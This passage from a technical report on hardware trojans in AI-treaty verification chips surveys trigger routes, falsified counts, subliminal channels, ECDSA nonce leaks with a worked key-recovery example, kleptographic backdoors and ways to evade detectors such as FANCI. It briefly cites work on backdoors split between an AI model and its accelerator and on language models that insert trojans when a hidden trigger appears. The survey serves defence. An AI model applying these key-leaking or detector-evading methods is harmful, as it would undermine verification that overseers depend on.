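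The vendor of a verification chip knows far more about how the chip will be used than someone attacking a general-purpose processor does. The agreement may fix the format of every report, the length of each challenge and the dates of inspections, and each of these can serve as a trigger.

Reports usually carry a date or serial number to stop the Prover from resubmitting old ones. A trojan could use either to time its activation. It could also stay dormant during inspections. If inspectors always restart the chip and send it a burst of challenges, the trojan could recognise this routine and suspend its payload until they leave. Inspectors should therefore vary their routine and send some challenges at times that neither the vendor nor the Prover can predict.

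A trigger could also arrive in a challenge. If the Verifier picks challenges at random, the vendor can't know them in advance, but the Prover may be able to send extra challenges of its own. Requiring the Verifier's signature on each challenge doesn't solve this, because a trojan in the receiving circuit could activate before the chip checks the signature, even if the chip then rejects the message. An examiner should therefore count every wire that carries unchecked data as a possible path for a trigger.

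The Prover can send the trigger through the measurements. It can shape the power consumption that a sensor records by starting and stopping work, and it sends the data that a network tap copies. Random sampling offers little protection. If a tap keeps one packet in a thousand at random, a Prover that repeats the trigger packet 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one copy through. A trojan placed before the sampling step would receive every copy.

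When the verification features are built into an AI chip, the Prover also controls what the chip runs. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between an AI model and the accelerator that runs it, so the model looks harmless when tested alone.

The trigger may not exist yet when the examiner sees the chip. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a trojan into a commercial AI accelerator design. The trojan did nothing until someone loaded data into it after delivery, and it increased the size of the circuit by only 0.24%. Any route for loading data or updates in the field therefore belongs on the list of inputs, even if the firmware never uses it.

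### What cutting the chip off can prevent

Disconnecting a chip from outside networks helps most against a distant attacker who needs to send a trigger. Trippel and colleagues say that triggers based on input data cannot target disconnected machines, because the attacker has to interact with the machine after it is installed. A verification chip is an exception, since it has to accept challenges to work. A vendor working with the Verifier could use a particular challenge value to start spying on the Prover or shut the device down.

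The Prover could insist that both sides contribute to each challenge. Each would commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the chip would receive a combination of the two. Neither side could then choose the value, so the Verifier would gain little from a trigger that depends on one specific challenge. The Prover would also have to prevent the Verifier from signaling through the timing of challenges, for example by delivering them at fixed intervals.

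Isolation does almost nothing against a Prover, which can supply data, heat or a voltage dip on the spot.

Time bombs, wear-based trojans and always-on trojans also work on an isolated chip. Cutting the power regularly would clear a simple counter. But a verification chip has to keep its keys, and perhaps its log, when the power is off, and a trojan could store its count in the same kind of memory.

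A chip can also have a connection that nobody declared. *Hardware Trojans* (2021), a set of lecture slides, describes an attacker who adds an antenna to a chip and uses it to exchange secret information or disable the device. The circuit's function stays the same, so tests of that function would miss the antenna. The slides describe it as undetectable, but an antenna is a metal structure that could show up in images. A shielded metal enclosure would weaken its signals even if the examiner missed it.

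## How a corrupted chip falsifies reports or leaks keys

Once its trigger fires, a trojan in a verification chip can change a measurement before the chip signs it. It can also pass the signing key to someone who then writes false reports on an ordinary computer, or hide data in messages that the agreement permits.

The simplest attack is to change the measurement. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations and a chip counts them. A trojan that made the counter skip every fourth operation would cause a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to be reported as 9 × 10²⁵. The report's signature would still be valid, because a signature shows only that the chip signed the number. Firmware attestation has the same weakness. The chip signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of its firmware, and a corrupted chip could sign the approved version's hash instead, since that hash isn't secret.

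A second measurement by a device from another supplier can expose a reading that was falsified before it was signed, provided the device's margin of error is smaller than the falsification. More careful signature checks don't help, because the false reading carries a valid signature. An examiner should also trace the path from the sensor or counter to the signing circuit, since any component along it can alter the reading. There is less to trace if the chip signs readings close to where they are measured.

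### Simmons and the missile count

The study of data hidden in signatures grew out of arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages from the silos needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), each silo would have had a sealed unit containing sensors and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, noticed that the Soviets could design the module so that its replies carried hidden information. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, so ten hidden bits would be enough to identify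 one silo among 1,000.

The NSA accepted that this could work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to cost. Some of the history is uncertain. The ScienceBlogs writer couldn't work out from Simmons's account how the original flaw worked, and a reader doubted that the story fitted the Minuteman at all. But Simmons published the mathematics of what he named the subliminal channel, so readers can check it without relying on the history.

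In his simplest example, the sender hides one bit in a message. The host of the monitoring equipment gets a key that decrypts every message, so it can confirm that each contains only the agreed text. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text, so the host sees nothing odd. A receiver who knows both keys can work out which one the sender used and read that as a 0 or a 1.

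Digital signatures can hide much more data. Many schemes require the signer to pick a random number for each signature, so a single message has an enormous number of valid signatures. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) replaced the random number in one such scheme, Taher ElGamal's, with a hidden message, and the signature still passed verification. The receiver solved the signing equation for the hidden message, which could be as long as the open one. To do this, the receiver needs the signer's private key, which also lets the receiver forge signatures. A vendor that loaded the keys into the chips would already have them.

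A chip can also hide a few bits in a signature for a receiver who doesn't have the key. It generates signatures until the last eight bits of one match the eight it has to send, and releases only that one. This takes about 256 attempts on average, and the released signature is valid.

### One equation and two unknowns

The random number that gives the hidden message its room also protects the signing key. The calculation below is for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. To sign a report, the chip computes

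s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here h is the hash of the report, treated as a number, d is the private key, and n is a fixed public number. "Mod n" means taking the remainder after division by n. The chip should pick a secret number k at random for every signature, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod n. To get r, the chip multiplies a fixed public point G on the curve by k and takes one coordinate of the resulting point. Nobody knows a practical way to recover k from that point.

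The signature consists of r and s, and anyone who has the report can compute h. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, so the key is safe. If somebody can predict k, only d is unknown. Multiplying both sides by k gives s·k = h + r·d, and subtracting h and dividing by r gives

d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

A small example shows the calculation. Take n = 23, a private key d = 12, k = 5, r = 7 and h = 11, and do the arithmetic modulo 23. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which is 1 modulo 23. The chip computes s = 14 × (11 + 7 × 12) = 1,330, which is 19 modulo 23. An attacker who knows that k was 5 computes 19 × 5 − 11 = 84 and divides by 7 to get 12, the private key. The same short calculation recovers real keys, which have about 256 bits.

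So a trojan can leak the key without transmitting it, just by making k partly predictable. According to *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), 32 to 64 signatures are enough to recover a 256-bit key if the attacker knows a handful of the leading bits of each k. *ECDSA* (2020), by the security company Trail of Bits, cites an attack that needed less than one bit of each k. Two signatures are enough if their k values have a known relationship, such as k₂ = 3k₁ + 5, because the attacker then has two equations and two unknowns.

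An examiner who tests the chip from outside sees the signature values r and s but never the secret number k. The specification RFC 6979 warns that automatic tests cannot reliably tell whether the source of randomness is good enough. A generator's output can pass every statistical test and still be predictable to its designer.

### A backdoor that only its owner can use

If k follows a simple pattern, anyone who finds the pattern can steal the key, not just the attacker. *Kleptography* (Young and Yung, 1997) describes backdoors that avoid this problem. The device's output looks random to everyone except the attacker, and even someone who takes the device apart and fully understands the backdoor can't use it.

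*How Perfect Offline Wallets Can Still Leak Bitcoin Private Keys* (Verbücheln, 2015) applies the method to ECDSA. In a simplified version, the attacker picks a private number a and stores the point A = a·G in the chip. The chip makes its first signature normally, with a random k₁, and stores k₁. For the second signature, it uses the hash of k₁·A as k₂.

The attacker needs only the two signatures. The r in the first signature narrows k₁·G to two candidate points, and the attacker can try both. Multiplying the correct point by a gives a·k₁·G, which equals k₁·A. The attacker hashes this to get k₂, then computes d from the second signature with the formula above. No one can do this without knowing a. Verbücheln's full version adds a random bit and some constants to make the outputs even harder to distinguish from honest ones.

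The attacker could be a verification chip's vendor that gives the Prover the backdoor's secret. The Prover could then use two signed reports to recover the chip's signing key and sign anything with it.

The backdoor needs extra storage and computation, which an examiner could look for in the chip but wouldn't see in its signatures. The chip has to store A, a constant of several hundred bits that the specification wouldn't mention, and keep k₁ between signatures in memory that survives a loss of power. It also has to do at least one more curve multiplication than an uncorrupted chip, which could make every second signature slower unless the chip does the work while idle.

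The attacker also has to know in advance which curve the chip will use. That was an obstacle for some older schemes, but an agreement would almost certainly specify one of the few standard curves. Verbücheln suggests using each key only once, because the leak needs two signatures from the same key. A Verifier could register a long list of single-use public keys before the chip goes into service, though it would also have to make sure that the chip hadn't generated those keys predictably.

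### Dual EC and the Juniper firewalls

The public specification of Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator, allows the same trick. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2006 with constants supplied by the NSA. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and uses two public points, P and Q. In each round it multiplies Q by the state, takes a coordinate of the result, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest. It also multiplies P by the state and uses a coordinate of that result as the next state.

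In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that anyone who had chosen the points so that P = e·Q, and had kept e, could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and recover state·Q. Multiplying by e gives state·P, and so the next state. A little more output shows which guess was right, and every later number is then predictable. Nobody could tell from the published points whether anyone had kept e. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and later removed it from its standard.

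Juniper Networks used Dual EC in the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which many organisations relied on for encrypted connections. The company had chosen its own Q, and it said that it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have hidden the output that an attacker needs. In 2012 somebody replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the system. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and reported in 2016 that a programming error had made the firewalls skip the second generator, which exposed the raw output. Whoever knew the e matching the new Q could record encrypted traffic and read it. The researchers demonstrated this by putting in a Q of their own and decrypting a connection.

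Juniper hasn't publicly named the culprit, and the programming error may have been innocent. The case matters to examiners because the malicious change was so small. It replaced one constant with another that looked equally random and left the surrounding code unchanged. A verification chip's specification should therefore say where every constant came from. The parties could, for example, derive each one by hashing a publicly agreed sentence, so that nobody could have chosen points with a secret relationship between them.

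### A random-number generator with altered transistors

A factory can weaken a random number generator even if its design and constants contain no backdoor. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues published a trojan that does this by changing only the doping, the chemical treatment that determines how a transistor behaves. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) explains how the trojan works and proposes fixes.

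The target generator collects physical noise, turns it into a 128-bit seed and a 128-bit key, and encrypts the seed with the key to produce each random number. Becker's trojan changes a few transistors in the storage cells that hold the seed and key, so that all 128 bits of the key and 96 bits of the seed never change, leaving 32 bits that vary. An honest generator has 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, but somebody who knows the fixed bits has only about 4.3 billion to consider, few enough for a computer to try them all.

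The output still passes statistical tests, because encryption gives unrelated results even for inputs that differ in only a few bits. The self-test is harder to pass. Each time the chip starts, it disconnects the noise source, feeds a fixed sequence through the generator, compresses the outputs into 32 bits and compares these with a stored value. A faulty generator has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching that value by accident. But the attacker knows the test sequence, so he can simulate different choices of fixed bits until one produces a match. This takes a few billion attempts, which is feasible.

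The trojan adds no gates or wires, so the layout doesn't change. Dubrova and colleagues consider the difference in power use too small to measure, and seeing the change in microscope images is difficult and expensive.

If a verification chip expanded one of these weakened numbers into k, an attacker could try each possible k, compute the matching r and see which one fits the signature. If the chip used the weakened generator to create its signing key, the attacker could instead compute the public key for each possible signing key and see which one matches the chip's. The chip doesn't have to send anything unusual in either case.

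Dubrova and colleagues propose making the test unpredictable. In one version, the user or a trusted third party programs a secret test key into the chip after manufacture, and the key determines the test sequence. In the other, a remote system sends a different sequence for each test. The factory then can't choose fixed bits that will pass, because it doesn't know the sequence in advance. Both methods assume a dishonest factory but an honest designer. A dishonest designer could build a self-test that always reports success, and so could a factory that altered the comparison circuit as well as the generator. Under an agreement, an inspector would do better to compare the chip's full test output with a simulation run on the inspector's own computer, because the 32-bit summary made the trojan possible.

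### Taking the choice of k away from the chip

Most of these attacks depend on the chip choosing a number, k, that nobody else can check. One response is to remove the randomness. Under RFC 6979, the chip derives k from the report and the private key by a fixed rule, so signing the same report twice must give the same signature. This is easy to test, and a chip that picks its own k would fail.

A trojan could follow the rule during tests and break it later. To check whether a particular signature followed the rule, an examiner needs the private key, which is meant never to leave the chip. Verbücheln notes that a user could check old signatures once the key has expired. An agreement could build on this by changing the keys every year, for example, and giving the old ones to both sides, who would then recompute every signature from the past year. The Verifier would need its own archive of the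 reports before each key was released, since anyone with an old key can forge old reports. The chip would also need a function that exports expired keys, which could itself be a weakness.

The fixed rule also helps an attacker who measures the chip's power use. Identical reports produce identical values of k, and *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* points out that this lets the attacker repeat the same secret calculation many times and pick out the signal. The Prover has the chip in its building and could do this unless every report contains something new, such as a serial number that the Prover can't reset.

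The chip could instead prove, without revealing k, that it had followed the rule. Cryptographers know how to build such zero-knowledge proofs, but Verbücheln warns that the proof is extra output that could itself carry hidden data.

Another approach is for two devices to choose k together. Verbücheln describes a protocol in which a second device, the supervisor, stands between the signing chip and the outside world:

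1. The chip picks a random t, computes T = t·G and sends the supervisor a hash of T. It can no longer change its mind.
2. The supervisor picks a random u and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip reveals T, and the supervisor checks it against the hash.
4. The chip signs with k = t·u.
5. The supervisor computes u·T, checks that it gives the r in the signature, and only then releases the signature.

The supervisor never learns k, because it doesn't know t. As long as one of the two devices is honest, the choice of k can't carry a hidden message to the outside. In a treaty, the Prover would naturally supply the supervisor, since it has the most to lose from a leak. Desmedt proposed the same role for the host country in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (1988), where the host adds its own randomness to each treaty verification message before passing it on. He also noted that one of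 his protocols could be adapted to two such intermediaries that don't trust each other.

This protects the Prover from a spying chip much better than it protects the Verifier from a cheating Prover. Verbücheln mentions that the chip can still leak information to the supervisor, here the Prover, through its choices of t. If a corrupted chip picks a t that the Prover can predict, the Prover can multiply it by its own u to get k, then use k to compute the signing key. The Verifier has to add its own randomness, for example from a second chip it supplied, or split the key between chips so that no single chip can leak it.

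Reusing a value of t is dangerous even if the chip is uncorrupted. If the Prover could make the chip sign twice with the same t and two different values of u, the Prover would know the ratio between the two values of k and could compute the key from the two signatures. In Verbücheln's faster version, the chip stores a list of t values in advance. It must delete each value before it releases the signature, or the Prover could cut the power between the release and the deletion and make the chip use the value again.

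The chip can also leak information by stopping halfway when the k it would have to use doesn't suit the attacker. Desmedt counted this as one bit of information, and the intermediary can notice the failure. An uncorrupted chip would rarely stop halfway, so the parties should agree on how many failures they will tolerate before they replace the chip.

Using a signature scheme without a k may be simpler. In the older form of RSA signatures, each message has exactly one valid signature for a properly formed key, so a Prover who verifies the signature with the public key knows that the chip could not have chosen a different one. According to the RFC Editor's text, RSA takes more computation, but a chip that signs a report every few minutes has time for it. The problem then moves to key generation. The chip could generate an RSA key that the vendor can predict, and Desmedt points out that even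 the public key can carry hidden data, though only once. A trojan could also deliberately miscompute a signature. If the chip uses a common shortcut for computing RSA signatures, one wrong result can reveal the private key to whoever receives it, which here would be the Prover.

### Cryptography that expects subverted parts

Since the Snowden leaks, cryptographers have tried to design schemes that remain secure when the attacker has supplied the implementation. Tang and Yung use the term "cliptography", in their paper *Cliptography*, for defences that redesign a specification to limit kleptographic attacks without changing the underlying algorithms. Earlier defences made awkward assumptions. One line of work assumed that the key was generated honestly, as Yung, Russell and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Cliptography*. Another protected a generator by hashing its output with an extra key,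 but assumed that the attacker did not know this key when he chose the generator's public parameters.

Later work dropped the first assumption and produced a signature scheme that stays unforgeable even if the attacker supplied every algorithm, including the one that generates the keys. It also produced a random-number generator in which a designer can't hide a backdoor of the Dual EC kind. Much of the protection comes from hashing. If a designer supplies public values with a secret relationship, a specification that hashes them before use destroys that relationship.

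Many of these results rely on a "watchdog", a tester that compares the supplied components with their specification, as in the work of Bemmann, Chen and Jager on public-key encryption. A watchdog can try only a limited number of inputs, so it may miss a time bomb or a rare trigger. Some constructions also need a small trusted part to combine the outputs of the untrusted ones, and in a chip somebody has to examine the silicon of that part. The theorems cover only what the algorithms output, so they don't cover a circuit that leaks the key by radio or through its power use.

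### Limiting what leaves the device

The Prover can cap the chip's output without anyone having to trust the chip, by routing every message through its own equipment and allowing only a fixed number of bits in a fixed format. The Prover can also keep a copy of each message.

The cap protects the Prover's largest secrets. If a chip sends one signed report a minute and hides 256 bits in each signature, it leaks about 17 megabytes a year. The weights of a large AI model can take up 500 gigabytes or more, so leaking them would take almost 30,000 years. But the cap does very little for small secrets. An encryption key for stored data fits into one signature, and a few bits can reveal which building a chip is in. To protect secrets this small, the parties have to remove the hidden channel, either by choosing k jointly or by using a scheme that allows only one signature per message.

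The count should include the timing of the messages. A chip that can send its report at any second within a minute can convey nearly six bits through that choice. Desmedt mentioned modulation and small variations in timing as channels that his protocols didn't cover. The Prover's relay can close these channels by holding every report until a set time and rebuilding the electrical signal so that its original shape isn't passed on.

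A cap does not keep the signing key from the Prover, because the Prover sees each message before the cap applies and controls the room the chip is in. If the Prover is working with the vendor, a single leaked value of k is enough for it to recover the key.

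## Checking the design files, bought-in blocks and design tools

A circuit that skews a count or leaks part of k is easiest to find while the chip's design is still source code that people can read. Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014) argue in *DeTrust* that a trojan is also most likely to be inserted at this stage, because the attacker needs no access to a factory. If the vendor is the suspected attacker, it already controls the design files.

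The examiner should ask for the RTL, the netlist, the layout and the cell library, along with the scripts, settings and version numbers of the software that produced them. A government that has signed an agreement can order its companies to hand these over. Both sides should record a hash of every file at handover, so that they can detect whether one is later swapped for a cleaner version.

### Listing every block

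The examiner shouldn't rely on the vendor's own list of the IP cores in the chip. When design software loads the RTL, it builds a tree of every block and the blocks inside it. The examiner can generate this tree and ask who wrote each block.

Some blocks will come without source code. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) describes netlists as the standard form in which suppliers deliver IP cores, and suppliers of memories and analogue circuits often deliver only a finished layout. The examiner can press the supplier for the RTL or ask the vendor to replace the block with an open design. If neither works, the block stays untrusted and the examiner has to check everything connected to it. Baker and colleagues call for heavily vetted open-source designs for secure boot and other security features, which would remove the problem for some of the most sensitive blocks.

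The circuits that interpret incoming commands are a good place to start reading. Researchers needed a lot of probing to find the hidden commands in the ProASIC3, the Fudan cards and the ESP32 from outside, but a command has to appear somewhere in the source code of the circuit that responds to it. The examiner can compare the commands in the code with the vendor's declared list. The examiner can also check the registers against the specification, because one that it doesn't call for may hold a hidden count. Careful reading is realistic for a small chip but not for a design with hundreds of millions of gates, so researchers have spent more than a decade on software that narrows the search.

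### Screening for logic that hardly ever matters

A trigger that hardly ever fires during testing also has inputs that hardly ever make a difference, and software can look for those.

Zhang and colleagues explain two such screens with a small circuit. Its output should be 1 only when two inputs, d1 and d2, are both 1. A trojan adds two more inputs, t1 and t2, and when both are 1, the output copies d2.

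FANCI, a program published in 2013, calculates how often flipping each input would change the output. The four inputs have 16 possible combinations, and flipping t1 changes the output in only two of them, which gives t1 a "control value" of 2/16, or 0.125. The value is also 0.125 for t2, 0.375 for d1 and 0.625 for d2. The average is 0.3125, and FANCI flags the output if the average is below a threshold the examiner sets. A high threshold flags many harmless wires, and a low one can miss the trojan.

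VeriTrust, from Zhang's group, relies on test runs, which FANCI does not need. VeriTrust records which input combinations came up during testing and works out whether the chip's behaviour in those tests can be explained without some of the inputs. If t1 and t2 were never both 1, the rule "d1 and d2" explains every result, so VeriTrust flags t1 and t2 as redundant. An examiner using VeriTrust should write their own tests, since a dishonest vendor could supply tests that make the results useless.

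*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2013 contest in which research groups tried to get backdoors past FANCI. The defenders, who included FANCI's creators, spent about an hour of manual work on each design. They caught every backdoor that stayed hidden in normal use, including one that waited for a 66-bit code. They missed most of the backdoors that were active often, such as one that switched on with the reset signal. FANCI is designed to ignore those because ordinary testing should catch them, so an examiner needs both FANCI and ordinary testing. The defenders also had trouble with a design that put a storage element between almost every pair of complex gates, because FANCI's analysis mostly stopped at storage elements.

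DeTrust turned that weakness into a systematic method. A trigger that compares 32 bits at once gives each input a control value of about one in two billion, which is easy to flag. If it compares the bits two at a time and stores each result before the next step, each input affects the result in half of all cases, as in any two-input AND gate. Zhang and colleagues defeated FANCI in this way. To defeat VeriTrust, they also mixed the trigger with the circuit's normal logic, so that its inputs no longer looked redundant. They proposed extensions to both screens but found that these took a great deal of computation and offered no easy fix.

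FANCI and VeriTrust are therefore mainly of historical interest, but FANCI is still worth running on bought-in blocks, whose suppliers may not have expected the check. A clean result on the vendor's own blocks means little, because the vendor can run FANCI first and adjust the trojan until it passes.

### Machine-learning detectors

Newer screens learn from data. In 2025 the design-software company Cadence organised a contest to find ten known kinds of trojan. Contestants received 30 labelled netlists for training, and the organisers tested their programs on 60 others, 40 with a trojan and 20 without. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) reports that the top five teams averaged an F1 score of 0.886 on the netlists with trojans. F1 combines the share of flagged gates that belong to the trojan (precision) with the share of the trojan's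 gates that the program found (recall), and a perfect score is 1. The teams wrongly flagged about 30% of the clean netlists. Under an agreement, such a false alarm could start a diplomatic dispute.

Nader Tehrani and colleagues then beat those scores without machine learning. Their search rules for the ten kinds of trojan scored an F1 of 0.957 and cleared 19 of the 20 clean netlists. One rule matches a chain of storage elements that feeds back on itself and mixes its last few bits with an encryption key. A language model they trained on the contest's data scored 0.254. It found 83% of the trojan gates, but only about a fifth of the gates it flagged belonged to a trojan.

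Much like antivirus signatures, the rules recognise threats that somebody has already described, so they could miss an eleventh kind of trojan written by a vendor. Several rules also identify related wires by their shared name, so scrambling the names in the netlist might be enough to defeat them.

Popryho and colleagues tried to detect trojans without using examples of them. Their software converts the netlist into an And-Inverter Graph, which expresses every gate as two-input AND gates and inversions. This removes most of the differences between cell types. The software then learns which connections are common in that design and ranks every gate by how unusual its connections are. Large chips repeat the same structures many times, so a trigger should stand out.

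They reported results for eight Trust-Hub circuits and six larger designs to which they had added trojans, the largest with 9.87 million nodes. An examiner who inspected the top 10% of each ranking would have found 60% of the trojan gates on average. The figure was 90% for each of the larger designs but averaged only 37% for the Trust-Hub circuits. For two of those, s13207 and s15850, it was 12% and 10%, about the same as picking gates at random. The chance that a random trojan gate ranks above a random harmless one averages 0.84 in the paper's results table and 0.81 in its conclusion. The rows of the table support 0.84.

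An examiner who recognises one trojan gate can trace its wires to the others, so missing some of the gates isn't necessarily a failure. The amount of inspection required is a bigger obstacle. The top 10% of the largest design is 987,000 nodes, and only 154 of them, about one in 6,400, belong to the trojan. A ranking also can't show that a chip is free of trojans, because every design has a top 10%, whether or not it contains one.

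Test circuitry can also look like a trigger because it is rarely active, and the Trust-Hub circuits in this study didn't contain any. Popryho and colleagues recommend filtering it out before running the software. That makes sense for an honest company checking a bought-in block. If the vendor is suspect, though, it would leave the test circuitry unchecked, which is where the ProASIC3's hidden function was.

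Some detectors work on the RTL instead of the netlist. *TrojanLoC* (2025), for example, uses a large language model to locate suspicious code. These detectors would suit an examiner who has the source, but a new chip would be as much of a challenge for them as for the netlist detectors.

### Why Trust-Hub scores may not carry over

Shakya, He and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, presented a set of circuits containing trojans because the field had no standard way to compare detection methods. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, calls Trust-Hub's collection the de facto standard. The collection contains many versions of the same few circuits with different trojans added, which can make a detector look better than it is.

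Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much detection scores depend on which gates are held back for testing. They trained the same detectors in different ways on 16 Trust-Hub netlists that came from five original circuits. In the easiest test, they mixed all the gates together and held some back, so a detector could train on most of a circuit and be tested on the rest of it. In the hardest test, they held back every version of one original circuit. The table gives the F1 scores for two common machine-learning methods, random forests and XGBoost.

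| What the detector had not seen in training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Some gates from the mixed collection | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One complete netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every version of one original circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Among the circuits with more than one version, all but two of the 46,628 harmless gates shared a name with a gate in another version. A detector trained on one version can therefore classify the gates in the next much more easily.

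A verification chip would be new to any detector, so the bottom row comes closest to the examiner's situation. There, the random forest found 39% of the trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.31% of the harmless ones, while XGBoost found 55% and wrongly flagged 0.74%. On a chip with a million gates, those rates would produce roughly 3,100 false alarms with the random forest and 7,400 with XGBoost. Xiao and colleagues caution that five original circuits are too few to predict how detectors would do on circuits in general. But *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* reports a similar problem with a different detector, which found 69% of the trojans in its main test set but whose F1 score fell to 0.06 when tested across different circuits.

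A vendor can also change its trojan in response to a new detector, while the trojans in a benchmark stay the same. FANCI and VeriTrust each caught every Trust-Hub trojan, but DeTrust defeated both detectors. An examiner who relies on a detector should at least keep its training data and settings secret from the vendor.

### When the design software adds the trojan

Even if the RTL is clean, the software that turns it into a netlist could add a trojan. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the same problem for ordinary software in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run, and programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson explained how to change a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second change made the compiler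 insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code.

The attacker could then delete both changes from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler would still add the password. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people from tools they don't trust.

Synthesis software could recognise a signing circuit and add a few gates to it, or layout software could put them in an empty area of the chip. Even a careful examiner wouldn't find the added gates in the RTL.

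An attacker could also corrupt the AI models that now write RTL. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) studies models that add a trojan when a request contains a hidden trigger, and proposes a defence that works without retraining the model. A corrupted model is easier to deal with than corrupted synthesis software, because its output is source code, which the examiner reads anyway. General AI tools such as ChatGPT have also lowered the skill needed to plant a flaw in a chip, according to NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws*.

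### Diverse double-compiling

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a defence against Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It needs a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same backdoor. The check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This gives a new compiler that behaves as the source code describes, though its machine code is different because a different compiler produced it.
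2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in that source, and was used to compile itself from it, the two files should be identical, because both are the output of the same program given the same input. Thompson's additions would show up as a difference. The second compiler can be slow and can even have its own backdoors, as long as they don't affect this check. Wheeler tried the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

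The comparison works only if the same input always produces the same output, and Baker and colleagues warned that chip-design software can fail to meet this condition. Layout software can't try every arrangement of millions of gates, so it may make random choices. It also splits the work between processors, which can finish in a different order each time. If honest runs can produce different layouts, a difference between two layouts is not evidence of a trojan. Wheeler's method also needs the suspect tool's source code, which chip-design software companies rarely publish.

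For a small verification chip, the vendor could fix the random choices the design software makes and run it on one processor. The examiner could then repeat every step and get identical files. This would show that nobody had edited the netlist or layout by hand, but it wouldn't rule out a trojan inserted by the software, because a corrupted tool could add the same one both times.

Synthesizing the design again with an unrelated tool would be a better check. The two netlists will use different gates, so comparing the files bit by bit is pointless, but both should compute the same results as the RTL.

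### Checking that the netlist and layout match the source

Equivalence checkers test whether the netlist behaves the same as the RTL. A typical one pairs each register in the netlist with its counterpart in the RTL, then proves that the logic leading into both gives the same result for every possible input. The proof covers even trigger values that no tester would think to try. It also doesn't depend on how the netlist was made, so it can expose gates added by corrupted synthesis software. The checker could be corrupted too, so the examiner should use at least two from different suppliers, on computers that the vendor hasn't touched.

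The settings and exceptions in the checker's report matter as much as the final "equivalent":

- Engineers often tell the checker to assume that the chip's test mode is off. Logic that works only in test mode then escapes the check, so the examiner should run it with test mode on as well.
- A counter that synthesis software added needs registers that the RTL doesn't have. The checker may list them as unmatched, and the examiner should get an explanation for each one.
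- IP cores without source code usually appear as "black boxes". The checker compares only their connections, so anything could be inside.
- RTL sometimes leaves a result undefined for certain inputs, and synthesis software can then choose any value. An attacker could use that freedom without making the netlist fail the check. The vendor should define those results wherever they could affect a count or a key.

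The layout needs its own check, in which software extracts the transistors and wires and compares them with the netlist and the circuit of each standard cell. The cell library needs checking too, because a corrupted cell's layout would match its corrupted circuit description. This is manageable because each type of cell needs checking only once. A2's capacitor would probably show up as an extra component if it were in the vendor's layout, but A2's creators assumed that the foundry would add it later. Checking the silicon against the layout is a separate task, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout with its source code as an open research problem.

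### When the specification is the problem

A chip with a backdoor can pass an equivalence check. A generator that implemented Dual EC exactly as NIST published it would pass, because the weakness was in the published design. A second key that the vendor wrote openly into the RTL would also pass, and would go undetected unless someone reading the RTL noticed it.

The examiner therefore also needs to establish that the design is harmless. One way is to write down properties that the chip must always have and use software to prove them. Unlike a test, a completed proof covers triggers that nobody has guessed. One property could be that the signing key affects no output except the signature. Another could be that each completed operation raises the count by exactly one, whatever the inputs and internal state. A trojan that left every fourth operation uncounted would violate this, and the software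 could produce a sequence of inputs that shows the violation.

A proof covers only the properties that someone has specified. Popryho and colleagues consider formal verification a substitute for a golden reference only when the specification captures every allowed behaviour, which they say is possible only for restricted kinds of design. Zhang and colleagues say that fully verifying a large circuit takes too much computation, and that a trustworthy model to verify it against may not exist. A small signing block is much better suited to formal verification than an AI chip. Even so, the property stated above for the key would allow a signature that leaks the key through a predictable k, because the signature is the one output that is supposed to depend on the key. The parties would also have to specify how the chip chooses k and prove that the circuit follows that rule.

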